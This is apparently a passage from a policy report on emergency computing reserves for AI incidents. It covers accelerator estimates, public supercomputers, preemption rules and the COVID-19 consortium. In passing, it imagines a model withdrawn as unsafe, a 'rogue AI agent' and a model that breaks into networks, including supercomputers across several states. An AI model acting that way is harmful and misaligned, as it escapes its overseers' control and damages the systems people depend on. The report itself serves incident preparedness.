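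$$\text{accelerators} = \frac{\text{average tokens per second} \times \text{peak factor}}{\text{tokens per second per accelerator} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The peak factor is demand in the busiest period divided by average demand. Utilisation is the share of a chip's full speed that the operator can count on after allowing for uneven requests, maintenance and breakdowns.

One large example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, video and intelligence reports to help staff choose and plan strikes. Maven began as a Pentagon AI programme in 2017, and the software company Palantir is its main industry partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. On its reported peak day, the system used 20 billion tokens, an average of about 231,000 a second.

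If load peaked that day at three times the average, the system would have had to handle about 694,000 tokens a second. If each accelerator processes 2,000 tokens a second and the operator can use 70% of that speed, or 1,400, the service needs 496 accelerators, or about 500. At the late-November B200 price of $9.52 an hour, renting 500 would cost about $114,000 a day, or $3.4 million for a 30-day month. Keeping them all year as a full duplicate would cost about $42 million. The American Security Project describes full duplication as the standard for a fault-tolerant data centre.

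The estimate changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 496 |
| Each accelerator handles 500 tokens a second | 1,984 |
| Each accelerator handles 9,200 tokens a second | 108 |
| The load is constant all day (peak factor of 1) | 165 |
| The peak is six times the average | 992 |
| The operator can use only 35% of each chip's speed | 992 |
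| Slow chips, high peak and low utilisation together | 7,937 |
| Fast chips and constant load together | 36 |

Speed per chip is the hardest number to choose. Chips read text much faster than they write it, because they can process many tokens of a prompt at once but must write an answer one token at a time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its servers, with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, read about 73,700 tokens a second or wrote about 14,800. Each chip therefore read roughly 9,200 tokens a second or wrote 1,850, so 2,000 is a reasonable guess for a service that mostly writes but far too low for one that mostly reads.

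The price of the AISI test gives a rough check. If the whole price went on chips, it implies about 1,150 tokens a second per B200. That figure already allows for idle time, so it needs no further adjustment for utilisation, and the Maven load would take about 600 accelerators. This is close to the estimate of 500, but partly by luck, since both estimates are rough.

The 20 billion figure is also uncertain. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) quoted it from an unnamed Pentagon spokesperson in May, and the Special Competitive Studies Project repeated it in August when it proposed its Strategic Compute Reserve. Breaking Defense does not say whether the total includes text that the models read as well as text they wrote, and it wrongly describes tokens as mathematical operations. If the models read most of those tokens rather than writing them, the service may have needed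 closer to 100 chips than 500.

The spokesperson also said that classified usage rose by 89% from month to month and unclassified usage by 38%, far less than the 4,425% rise in peak daily tokens. Perhaps the smaller figures count users or sessions, and each person was giving the system much longer tasks. Or the peak day may have been far above a normal wartime day. In either case, the 20 billion figure is a measure of peak-day demand and is little help in estimating demand over the rest of the month.

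The rise may be more useful to planners than the total. Before it, usage peaked at about 442 million tokens a day, for which the formula gives only 11 accelerators. A replacement sized from that figure would have had about a fortieth of the accelerators needed during the war, even after allowing for a busy period at three times the average. Civilian services may never see such a jump, but a benefits office or a health helpline could get several times its usual questions after an AI incident, so the planner should multiply the average load accordingly before using the formula.

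Most civilian services would need much less than Maven. According to Breaking Defense, one heavy user, such as someone writing code with AI, can use up to 250,000 tokens a day. A department with 10,000 such users would need 2.5 billion tokens a day, or 62 accelerators on the same assumptions. Even a small office might need an eight-chip server just to hold a large model.

These estimates could be too low if departments use AI agents. Only 274 runs the length of AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra would use as many tokens as Maven did on its peak day. A department that uses AI to answer questions this year and to run long tasks next year may need many times as much computing capacity for the same number of staff.

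### What a substitute needs besides chips

The most obvious need is permission to run another model. A closed model requires a licence, and sensitive government work also requires accreditation, the official approval that a system is secure enough for a given kind of data. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects. An agency that starts looking for a second supplier only after losing its first may therefore wait much longer for approval than for chips.

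A licence for a second developer's model does not reserve any computing capacity to run it. If a leading model proved unsafe and its developer withdrew it everywhere, thousands of companies would turn to the remaining developers at once, and the one the government had a contract with might have no capacity to spare. The withdrawn model's chips would be idle, but many would be in its developer's data centres and set up for that developer's software.

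An open-weight model avoids part of this problem. The government can download the weights in advance and keep copies in several places, so no supplier can take them back. It can run the model on any suitable machines, including those the withdrawn model was using. However, the government would have to maintain the model itself, and without a developer's private serving software it might need several times as many chips for the same load.

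A government that switched to an open-weight model would also have to accept weaker performance on some tasks. GLM-5.2's performance on AISI's easier network suggests that a good open-weight model could summarise documents or sort applications well enough, but harder work might have to wait. Some governments would refuse to use GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek's V4-Pro for sensitive work because both come from Chinese companies. And if the original model was withdrawn because of a trick that works on many models, the open-weight replacement might have the same weakness.

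The substitute also needs prompts and tools that work with it. Staff write prompts for a particular model, and a different one may fail to follow them correctly or send a database a request in the wrong format. When the Pentagon receives a new version of Claude, it and its cloud providers test the model on prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and people. A replacement from another company should get at least as much testing. Running the tests takes little compute. One accelerator processing 2,000 tokens a second would finish a thousand tasks of 10,000 tokens each in less than an hour and a half. Staff would need far longer to write the tasks, judge the answers and correct the prompts.

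Running the old and new models side by side for a while before switching is safest. If the new model handled a tenth of Maven's peak-day load during this trial, it would need about 50 accelerators while the old model still occupied the rest. An agency that has to shut the old model down immediately can't run such a trial, which is a good reason to run one in an ordinary month.

The government also has to decide which services to restore first. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the American public sector, where the system's output is the main basis for important decisions. The organizations that run these systems could start by recording how long people could manage without each one. A system that sorts emergency calls might have only minutes, so its substitute should be running all the time. A hospital might manage for a day with handwritten notes,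 while an office that uses AI to draft reports could probably wait for weeks.

This ranking can reduce the number of accelerators needed. If only a fifth of a Maven-sized load had to return on the first day, about 100 would be enough. If the agency could also spread that work evenly over day and night, the peak factor would fall from 3 to 1 and the agency would need only about 33.

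## Computing that governments own

A government that owns machines for emergencies can leave them idle until it needs them, or it can let researchers and agencies use them and interrupt that work in an emergency. Sharing them is far cheaper, but somebody must have a clear right to interrupt the users. Several governments already own, or partly own, enough chips for most of the jobs described so far. Of the big public programmes, though, only the European Union's supercomputers have a written rule that gives emergencies direct access, and that rule does not say whether the operator may stop work that is already running.

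### The cost of waiting

Preemption saves money because emergencies are rare. The yearly cost of keeping a reserve ready is roughly:

$$\text{yearly cost} = \text{chips} \times \text{hourly rent} \times 8{,}760 \times \text{share of the year out of ordinary use}$$

For an idle reserve the share is 1, so the cost is the $83 million a year already estimated for 1,000 B200s. If researchers use the same chips and an emergency takes them away for 30 days once every five years, the share is 1.6% and the cost falls to about $1.4 million a year. Switching off idle chips would save little money, because electricity is a small part of their cost.

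This saving assumes that the ordinary work is worth about as much as the chips. A government that buys 1,000 chips for emergencies and then looks for something to run on them may get much less value from that work. It would do better to start with machines that its scientists need anyway and add the right to take them back in an emergency.

Busy machines are also more likely to work in an emergency. Chips and cooling pumps fail often, and users complain within hours. In an unused data centre, a fault could go unnoticed for months, and good engineers are unlikely to stay at a site with nothing to do. Idle machines are available sooner, because no users have to be moved off them first. A government could get most of that advantage by keeping a single eight-chip server free, for about $670,000 a year, and starting its first tests there while the operator clears the other machines.

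### What preemption asks of ordinary users

People who run long calculations on a preemptible machine have to save their progress regularly. If a job on 500 chips saves every four hours, an interruption loses only two hours of work on average, or 1,000 chip-hours, while a job that never saves loses everything. The chips in a large training run work in step, so taking half of them usually stops the whole run.

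The wait after an interruption sets users back more than the interruption itself. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, is a useful example because its rules are public. UKRI, the British government's research funder, invites projects in its *AIRR compute opportunity* to apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on the machine, to use over six or twelve months. A project with the largest allocation, spread over a year, keeps about 160 chips busy. An emergency that took 500 chips for a month would use only 0.75% of the machine's yearly capacity, but it would stop about three such projects for that month.

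Researchers who lost hours to preemption could not easily catch up, either. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Resource Management Model*, projects should use their hours evenly, because using a year's allocation in one month would be unfair to others. A government that wanted researchers to accept preemption would have to return the lost hours, relax this rule for the affected teams and extend their deadlines. It should also tell researchers before they apply that their jobs could be preempted.

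Some work should not go on a preemptible machine. A protein simulation can wait a month, but a service that answers calls from the public has to keep running, and moving it during an AI incident might cause a second emergency. This limits how much of its reserve a government can use for its own AI services.

### Public machines in late 2026

The main public programmes differ a great deal in size and in what the government actually owns:

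| Programme | Accelerators | Public money | Written right to emergency access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Lent by partners | No single figure | None announced |
| Genesis Mission (US) | About 100,000 planned at one site | Over $5 billion for the whole programme | None announced |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, plus the smaller Dawn | £300 million for the first phase | No, though the operator can stop jobs for other reasons |
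| EuroHPC supercomputers (EU) | Roughly 25,000 at the largest site | EU pays up to half of the largest machines | Yes, but perhaps not to stop running jobs |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | At least 100,000 planned at each of seven sites | €10 billion on offer | Not yet |

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models belonging to agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in 2024, and it has supported over 800 projects. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with colleagues in Texas, to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure. NSF describes NAIRR's purpose as research, education and training. Because the computers belong to other organisations, NSF would need their agreement to interrupt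 work running on them.

The Department of Energy has more direct control over the machines at its national laboratories. It leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments, a first round of 278 projects and a consortium of over 340 members, including 157 companies. Microsoft promised $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years.

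The department's largest planned machine is Solstice. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, put its capacity at the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s and expected it to start running in 2026. The department could probably order its own laboratories to make room for emergency work. But it is building Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle, so its right to interrupt other work on Solstice would depend on its agreements with them.

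Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, according to SETsquared (2025), a business-support partnership of universities. Each superchip combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator of the H100's generation. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for projects, puts the first phase of the AI Research Resource at £300 million. That phase covers Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge whose original accelerators came from Intel. The government has also committed £1 billion to expand the country's computing capacity twentyfold in five years.

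Isambard-AI is large enough for most examinations. Finding a fault that occurs once in 1,000 long runs would take about 315 B200s for a week. Even if each of Isambard-AI's chips does only a third as much work as a B200, about a sixth of the machine would be enough. However, the same test needs at least 53,000 chip-hours, and the two quick routes that SETsquared lists for ordinary access offer at most 10,000 and 20,000. The larger allocation is for small and medium-sized organisations.

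The operator's powers come close to preemption. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow the university to halt a program to protect its own interests, the system or other users' work, and to withdraw functions to deal with an emergency or meet a government authority's requirements. The university accepts no liability when the machine is unavailable. A minister who asked for the machine would therefore probably get it, but the terms don't specify who decides, how quickly the university must act or what displaced users receive.

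Those terms would also hamper the emergency team. They forbid work above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security classification. They also require users to publish their useful results, and nobody would want to publish a dangerous model's methods of attack. According to STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), every user needs approval from the government, its research funders or the university. Officials could approve a team and write separate terms for it now, at almost no cost.

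The European Union has gone furthest towards an emergency rule. Its joint supercomputing body with member states, EuroHPC, owns or co-owns machines across the continent. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) requires EuroHPC's executive director to grant direct access, when the EU requests it, for emergencies, crisis management and cases essential to security and defence. An AI incident could easily qualify, and the response team would then skip the usual competition for computer time, in which independent experts judge proposals.

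But direct access may only mean a place at the front of the queue. The regulation leaves the practical conditions to EuroHPC's governing board and does not mention stopping jobs that are already running. Many supercomputing centres limit a job to a day or two, so the delay might be bearable. However, a team that needs thousands of chips at once could have to wait for many jobs to finish.

The EU also controls only part of the time on each machine, at most half on the largest ones and 35% on mid-range ones. The countries that host and help pay for the machines control the rest. In slides from April 2021, shortly before the regulation, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2021) described granting only "a small percentage" of access time without a competition, for crises and other exceptional cases. This need not be a serious limit if the emergency team can use the time all at once. For example, 5%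 of the EU's yearly time on a machine would equal its entire share for 18 days.

The planned gigafactories will be much larger but rely more on private money. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that each will have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the capacity of the AI data centres running in the EU today. The European Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes that private investors will add €20 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened in July, and that the chips will be American.

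Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it. Both get computer time in proportion to their contributions. At the maximum, the EU's share of a 100,000-chip site would equal 17,000 chips, more than enough for any examination in the earlier table. The governing board must write rules for using this time on security projects, but the emergency clause for EuroHPC's supercomputers does not clearly extend to gigafactories. Only EU-funded research projects have guaranteed scheduling priority. Adding an emergency exception before the sites open would be much easier than taking time away from those researchers afterwards.

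Smaller countries have useful machines as well. Switzerland's Alps has 10,752 GH200s, about twice as many as Isambard-AI, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s. Both exist mainly for research. The Swiss weather service also runs its forecasts on part of Alps, so a research centre can evidently protect an essential public service on a shared machine. Unlike AI incidents, however, forecasts run on a timetable.

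### The spy agencies' missing chips

The American intelligence agencies' computing shortage in 2026 is the most discouraging evidence on dedicated government capacity. Their classified networks run mainly on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon operates the machines, but the agencies can use them all year. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion for advanced chips and the facilities to run them. Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner, and experts expected the agencies to need even more later.

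The sum was enough to rent about 108,000 B200s for a year at the late-November price, but the agencies could not put rented commercial chips on a classified network. Their existing classified data centres could not house Grace Blackwell superchips, because the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years to build suitable facilities. Amazon had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025, but new classified data centres would take time to build even if Congress approved the $9 billion quickly.

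The shortage was visible before this. According to Mahmood, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 H100s for classified work in 2025. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the department with so much computing power on classified networks. At one byte per parameter, 28 H100s can hold two copies of a trillion-parameter model, with little memory left to run them.

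The NSA's workaround, keeping Anthropic's model, was possible only because the model happened to run on the older chips too, though less efficiently. It also required the White House's permission and a classified contract, which officials were still finalising in May. They left out the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and included a ban on using the model on Americans' data. New chips alone would not have given the NSA the latest ChatGPT, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

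Most civilian agencies could avoid the shortage of secure buildings by using ordinary data centres. But a government that wanted to hold the weights of a dangerous model would face the same shortage, probably with much less money.

### Old chips and slow buildings

Isambard-AI also shows how quickly public machines age. Its builders settled the design in early 2024 and opened the full system in mid-2025, the same year Nvidia released its Blackwell generation of chips. So Britain's best public machine was a generation behind almost as soon as it was complete. It is still very useful, but if a developer prepared its newest model only for Blackwell chips, that model would not be ready to run on Isambard-AI.

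European law generally requires EuroHPC to keep its largest supercomputers for at least five years before selling them or passing them to their hosts. Under the 2021 regulation, it can upgrade each machine only once, for no more than 30% of the original purchase cost. These limits are reasonable for a physics laboratory, but they could leave an emergency reserve relying on chips that are four or five generations old.

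Replacing some of the chips every year would help. If a government with a 1,000-chip reserve replaced 250 each year, it would always have 250 fairly new chips and none much older than four years. The older ones could run open-weight models or read network records. But the government would have to pay for this every year, and legislators often find it easier to fund a new supercomputer than to keep an old one up to date. Carroll, who prefers the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model, argues against stockpiling chips altogether.

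New computing centres take a long time to build, even when a government considers them urgent. *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, from the University of Bristol, gives a timeline from confirmed funding in late 2023 to full operation in mid-2025, which the university calls "unusually compressed". The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in April 2025, and firms could not bid until 15 months later. Mahmood proposes that the US government build or convert secure data centres with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, and considers 18 months ambitious but possible. Such a centre would be good preparation for an emergency in 2028, but it would not be ready for one next month.

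Mahmood would reduce the cost by giving cloud companies part of the ownership or revenue. But a company that shares the revenue will want paying customers on the machines, and somebody will have to compensate those customers or the company when the government takes over the machines in an emergency. The government should settle those terms before it accepts the company's money.

### A small secure facility for emergency assessments

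The most relevant proposal for AI incidents, and one of the smallest, is to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Department of Commerce team that tests AI models. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes giving the expanded center, "CAISI+", its own secure computers and a formal role in emergencies.

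In a crisis, CAISI+ would assess the danger and report directly to the president and the National Security Council. Its director could call emergency meetings of senior security officials and issue warnings like those for terrorism. Between emergencies, staff would test new models for dangerous abilities and study how to make models more reliable.

The plan centres on an air-gapped facility, whose computers have no connection to outside networks. It would meet "Security Level 5", the highest in a scheme from the research organisation RAND, at which defences should withstand attacks by the most capable states. According to the memo, this is essential because CAISI+ could not otherwise host companies' model weights at acceptable risk. Less sensitive tests would run on Department of Energy machines under a separate agreement.

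The facility would need only 128 to 512 leading GPUs. By the earlier estimates, within a week 128 B200s could easily find a fault that occurs once in 100 long runs, and 512 could find one that occurs once in 1,000. Finding a one-in-10,000 fault would take over 3,000, so the agreement with the Energy Department matters, provided the laboratories are made secure enough for the model in question.

The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost at $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Chips would account for a minority of the annual cost, with 128 B200s renting for about $11 million a year and 512 for about $43 million. Much of the rest would presumably pay for security and the proposed 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year in mid-2025, and Mahmood puts its staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees. Mahmood separately recommends giving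 it $50–100 million a year, which is not far from the Federation's estimate of running costs.

CAISI+ could preempt ordinary work more easily than a university could, because its own staff would be the ordinary users and in an emergency would switch from one set of tests to another using the same tools. They would also know how to load an unfamiliar model and search for faults, which the staff of a general supercomputer might have to learn during the crisis. The proposal would do little for the other emergency uses, since 512 chips would be barely enough to replace a service the size of Maven and could not test thousands of organisations' networks in a week.

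Under the memo's plan, construction of the secure facility would begin 12 to 18 months after the start, with full capacity coming later. Until then, CAISI would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department.

### OpenAI's request and the subsidy objection

In the May letter that compared compute to oil, Lehane asked Congress for computing that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". The case for control is strongest when a company is part of the problem, because investigators with their own machines do not have to rely on that company's computers for evidence. They also avoid the risk that a cloud company will have no chips to rent because it is using them for its own models.

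Lehane's main example, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, supports the argument for buying early, because researchers there could run o3 without waiting for a new data centre. But the laboratory announced this on 28 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, so it evidently did not get the newest model immediately even though it had the chips.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested something similar on 6 November 2025. He wrote that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, and that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made sense, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) adds that Altman imagined governments buying large amounts of computing power and deciding how to use it. He also saw a role for government in catastrophes such as a nationwide cyberattack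 carried out with AI. That scenario is closer to an AI incident than most arguments for public compute are, but Altman did not explain how a reserve would help.

The timing made people suspicious. A day earlier Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had said that a government guarantee could make it cheaper for AI companies to borrow for chips and data centres. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that Friar answered "Exactly" when asked whether this meant a federal backstop. After heavy criticism Friar withdrew the remark, and Altman denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI was then planning about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years.

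OpenAI also had a direct commercial interest in the May request. New chips for the spy agencies would let it offer its newest models for work that Anthropic's models were already doing. According to CIOL, OpenAI also hoped to sell computing capacity, which could make it a supplier of the machines as well as the models. Lehane may still be right about the shortage, which government officials described independently. But Congress should get its estimate of how many chips to buy from someone who won't profit from the purchase.

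The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objects to government support for AI infrastructure in general. Its paper *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government has already begun to bail out AI companies. The examples include tax breaks for data centres, direct investments in AI companies, faster government adoption of AI and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centres.

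An emergency reserve could become one more item on that list. If demand for chips fell and data centres stood empty, their owners would have a strong incentive to offer them to the government as a strategic reserve. The government would then be paying for machines because the companies could not sell them, and the machines might be in the wrong place or lack the security it needed. Reports of unsold servers in late 2026 make this a practical concern.

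Altman replies that the profits from public machines should go to the public. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* quotes him as saying a reserve should be "for the government's benefit, not the benefit of private companies". This answers only part of the objection. The government still pays chip makers and builders, whatever happens to the machines later, and model developers gain a customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects to hit $20 billion in annual revenue* (2025) places Altman's requests somewhere between no subsidies and targeted industrial policy, which seems fair.

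A better reply is that the reserve needed for an AI incident is too small to rescue any AI company. OpenAI's planned commitments averaged $175 billion a year. The highest estimate for running CAISI+ is less than a thousandth of that, and most of it would not go to AI companies. The objection is stronger against the $9 billion request, and stronger still against buying 100,000 chips without listing the emergencies that would require them.

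The government can also choose terms that make a subsidy less likely. It could buy by open competition, require that the machines run models from several developers, and publish how much of their time goes to public work. Most importantly, it could insist on a written right to clear the machines of other work in an emergency. If a company wants public money for a strategic reserve but refuses that term, it is asking for an ordinary subsidy.

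## Pooling existing supercomputers: the US National Strategic Computing Reserve

A government can borrow existing computers for emergencies instead of buying chips. The United States did this in 2020, when agencies, companies and universities lent supercomputers to scientists studying COVID-19. Officials then planned a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, but five years after they published the plan, there is no sign that the reserve has lent any computers. Pooling can work within days when the research is open, but it would be much less suitable for examining a dangerous model in secret.

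### How the COVID-19 consortium worked

The idea for the Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium came from IBM, according to *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* by Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped to run it. On 17 March 2020 Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, took the proposal to Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer. The president announced the consortium five days later. Its founding members included the Department of Energy, NSF, NASA, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

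The members had no time to negotiate contracts, so they stated that they would provide machines and expertise free of charge, at their own risk and without liability to one another. To handle applications, they borrowed a system that already processed nearly 2,000 requests a year for time on research computers. Building a new one would surely have taken longer than the whole launch.

Research teams applied through a website. Scientists from many organisations then judged how much each project might help against the pandemic, whether its method was sound, whether it needed a supercomputer and whether the team knew how to use one. A second committee, drawn from the organisations lending machines, matched each approved project to a computer or a cloud provider. Researchers could ask for a machine they already knew. The host then opened an account under its usual rules, typically within a day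 or two because staff put these requests first.

The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March. By 9 May the consortium had received 100 proposals.

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium began with 16 systems and more than 330 petaflops, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020). (One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) Within several months, the COVID-19 consortium had 43 members and over 600 petaflops. By October 2021, it had reviewed over 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects. Brase and colleagues give slightly later totals of over 200 proposals and over 115 projects. The consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022.

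The figure of 600 petaflops is the combined size of the systems to which members offered access, and the pandemic projects had only part of that capacity. The organisers never connected the machines to a common accounting system, so they lacked good data on how much the projects used.

Although the pool had 43 members, its capacity was also concentrated. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 200 petaflops and Japan's Fugaku supplied about 89, together nearly half of the total. Summit's 27,648 GPUs were more than half of the pool's GPUs, so a long outage at Oak Ridge would have removed most of them.

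Petaflops are a poor measure of capacity for AI work. Many of the pooled machines had no GPUs. Each of Summit's GPUs had 16 GB of memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would have needed at least 63 of them, compared with six modern 192 GB chips. A government that wants a pool for AI incidents should count the accelerators that can run current models.

### Whether the projects changed the pandemic response

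By the end of 2021 the projects had produced over 70 publications, data sets and other products. Some projects had practical aims. A Duke University team simulated air flow through a ventilator so that hospitals could share one between patients whose lungs differed, and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers in San Diego published forecasts of hospital and intensive-care beds for each county on a California public health website. A University of Tennessee group identified three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious in experiments, and two of the compounds it had found were in clinical trials by early 2022.

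The organisers chose these highlights themselves, and most describe work that had not reached patients. A regulatory application does not mean that hospitals are using shared ventilators, and many drugs fail in trials. The California forecasts probably came closest to helping officials make decisions, though Brase and colleagues name no decision that changed because of them.

They judge the direct, near-term impact to be "mixed" overall, which is believable because they had every reason to be more generous. Projects involving patients had the most direct route to saving lives but were less successful than the basic science. The medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, privacy rules limited their use of patient data, and the consortium had few links to the people treating the sick. There seems to be no independent evaluation.

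Some of the research would have gone ahead without the consortium. NSF had offered its machines to COVID-19 researchers on 5 March, and Google was already offering $20 million in cloud credits. The consortium added a single place to apply and a quick way to match projects to machines. This was useful, but nobody has measured how much time it saved.

A pandemic is a long emergency, so results that arrived after six months could still help, but they might be too late after an AI incident. The missing link to front-line doctors has a close equivalent in AI incidents, because a discovery about why a model misbehaves matters only if it quickly reaches someone who can restrict the model or switch it off.

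### What the lenders gave up

The National Science and Technology Council officially reviewed the consortium in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the White House blueprint for a permanent reserve. The pandemic researchers used the machines for free, but the review describes a heavy extra workload for the staff who improvised the scheme. The machines' regular users also had to wait, which delayed other science, and the council worried about the long-term effect on American competitiveness. It did not quantify any of these effects.

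Another problem was that the consortium accepted only open, publishable work, because its members had no formal agreements and were mixing public and private machines. This probably kept out some companies that were developing treatments. NSF's 2022 slides, *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, conclude that substantial private involvement requires rules on intellectual property in advance. The council called a scheme limited to fundamental research "inadequate for many of the most important" uses of a reserve, including cybersecurity and defence.

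The organisers also regretted not working earlier with the federal health and disaster agencies, which knew what the response needed. In Europe, the supercomputing partnership PRACE already had a plan for a fast-track programme in a crisis and put it into practice in 2020, according to ICIQ, a Catalan chemistry institute.

### The 2021 blueprint

The council proposed a standing coalition modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and on the Merchant Marine, its counterpart for ships. Providers could come from government, universities, companies and nonprofits, and would sign agreements in advance to contribute computers, software, data and experts. The government might pay for some extra capacity at federally funded providers, which could use it for their own work in ordinary times. In return, they would hand over a much larger share of their machines in an emergency.

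The users would be scientists and engineers, who would apply much as they did in 2020. In each proposal, they would explain how ready their team was, how the work would help and which machines they needed. They would also include a plan to publish the results, data and code.

A programme office would recruit the providers, negotiate the agreements and manage the applications. It would also write the conditions, or triggers, for activating the reserve and standing it down. A separate federal body would approve activations and oversee the office, and an advisory board would review how well the reserve was working. If a crisis matched none of the triggers, the office could still ask the oversight body to activate the reserve. That exception would matter for AI incidents, because the council's examples of emergencies are hurricanes, pandemics, chemical spills and endangered space missions. AI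 appears in these examples only as a tool for helping people make decisions.

The office would run an exercise at least once a year, partly so that the people who run supercomputers could get to know the epidemiologists and hurricane modellers who might suddenly need them. An AI version would have to introduce these operators to model evaluators and to the developers' engineers.

The council had asked the public for advice and received only seven responses, four of them from the consortium's executive committee or members. One of those four respondents, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, argued that providers should not be able to opt out once their machines matched a need. That would make the reserve far more dependable, though it might discourage companies from joining. The company also warned that a crisis could disable the reserve's own computers. This is a bigger worry with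 AI than with a hurricane, because a model that breaks into networks could reach supercomputers in several states at once.

The blueprint has three cost estimates:

| Part of the reserve | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Programme office | $2 million a year |
| Shared software platform for applications, accounts and jobs | $2 million a year |
| Extra computing capacity | 20% of an agency's yearly spending on computing resources |

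The office and platform together would cost about as much as renting 48 B200s for a year at the late-November price, so almost all the money would go on the extra capacity. The 20% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from the experience of agencies the council does not name.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 B200s and the government pays for another 200, at about $17 million a year. Researchers normally use all 1,200, but the reserve takes 600 in an emergency. Over a year, the researchers get more computing than their original 1,000 chips would provide if emergencies last less than four months in total, because 200 extra chips for twelve months equal 600 lost chips for four. The government gets emergency use of 600 chips for a fifth of the $83 million a year that 1,000 idle ones would cost.

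On average, this arrangement is good for ordinary users, and better than those at most public machines. But losing half the machine at once would still disrupt their work. Extra chips in the autumn do little to help a doctoral student whose project stops for a month the following spring.

### A gas spill and a volcano

In August 2024 a pilot office for the reserve held a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary crisis. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a one-day meeting of 20 experts, mostly from government agencies and national laboratories. The nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), where Cohen and Patel worked, ran the meeting. According to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), it was the reserve's first such exercise, although the blueprint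 had recommended one every year.

The participants first considered a huge spill of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay. They then discussed an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State at two points, one week and six months after it began. Neither scenario was an AI incident. The office wanted disasters in which heavy computing would help research, such as predicting how the gas would affect the bay or how ash would change the climate.

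The clearest finding was about legal authority. Participants thought that agencies could solve most technical problems fairly quickly if they put in enough effort. Getting permission to share a machine, however, could take months and might require action by Congress or the president, even during a crisis. Participants' notes in the report give some examples:

- NASA would need emergency authority to open its computers to people who are not already in its systems.
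- The National Institutes of Health would need it to give people access to restricted health data.
- Only users with security clearances can run work on the Defense Department's supercomputers.

This finding applies well to AI. NASA's rules on outside users would presumably be just as much of an obstacle to outsiders examining a rogue AI agent. Congress could settle such permissions before an emergency, whether or not it also grants powers to compel private companies.

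Other parts of the exercise are less helpful. Its organisers deliberately left out private companies at this stage, but in an AI incident the developer might hold the only copy of the model and much of the evidence. The scenarios also didn't include anyone trying to steal anything. Agencies that have to publish their data did say they would struggle to work with agencies or companies that must keep theirs private, and a model's weights would be an extreme case of that problem.

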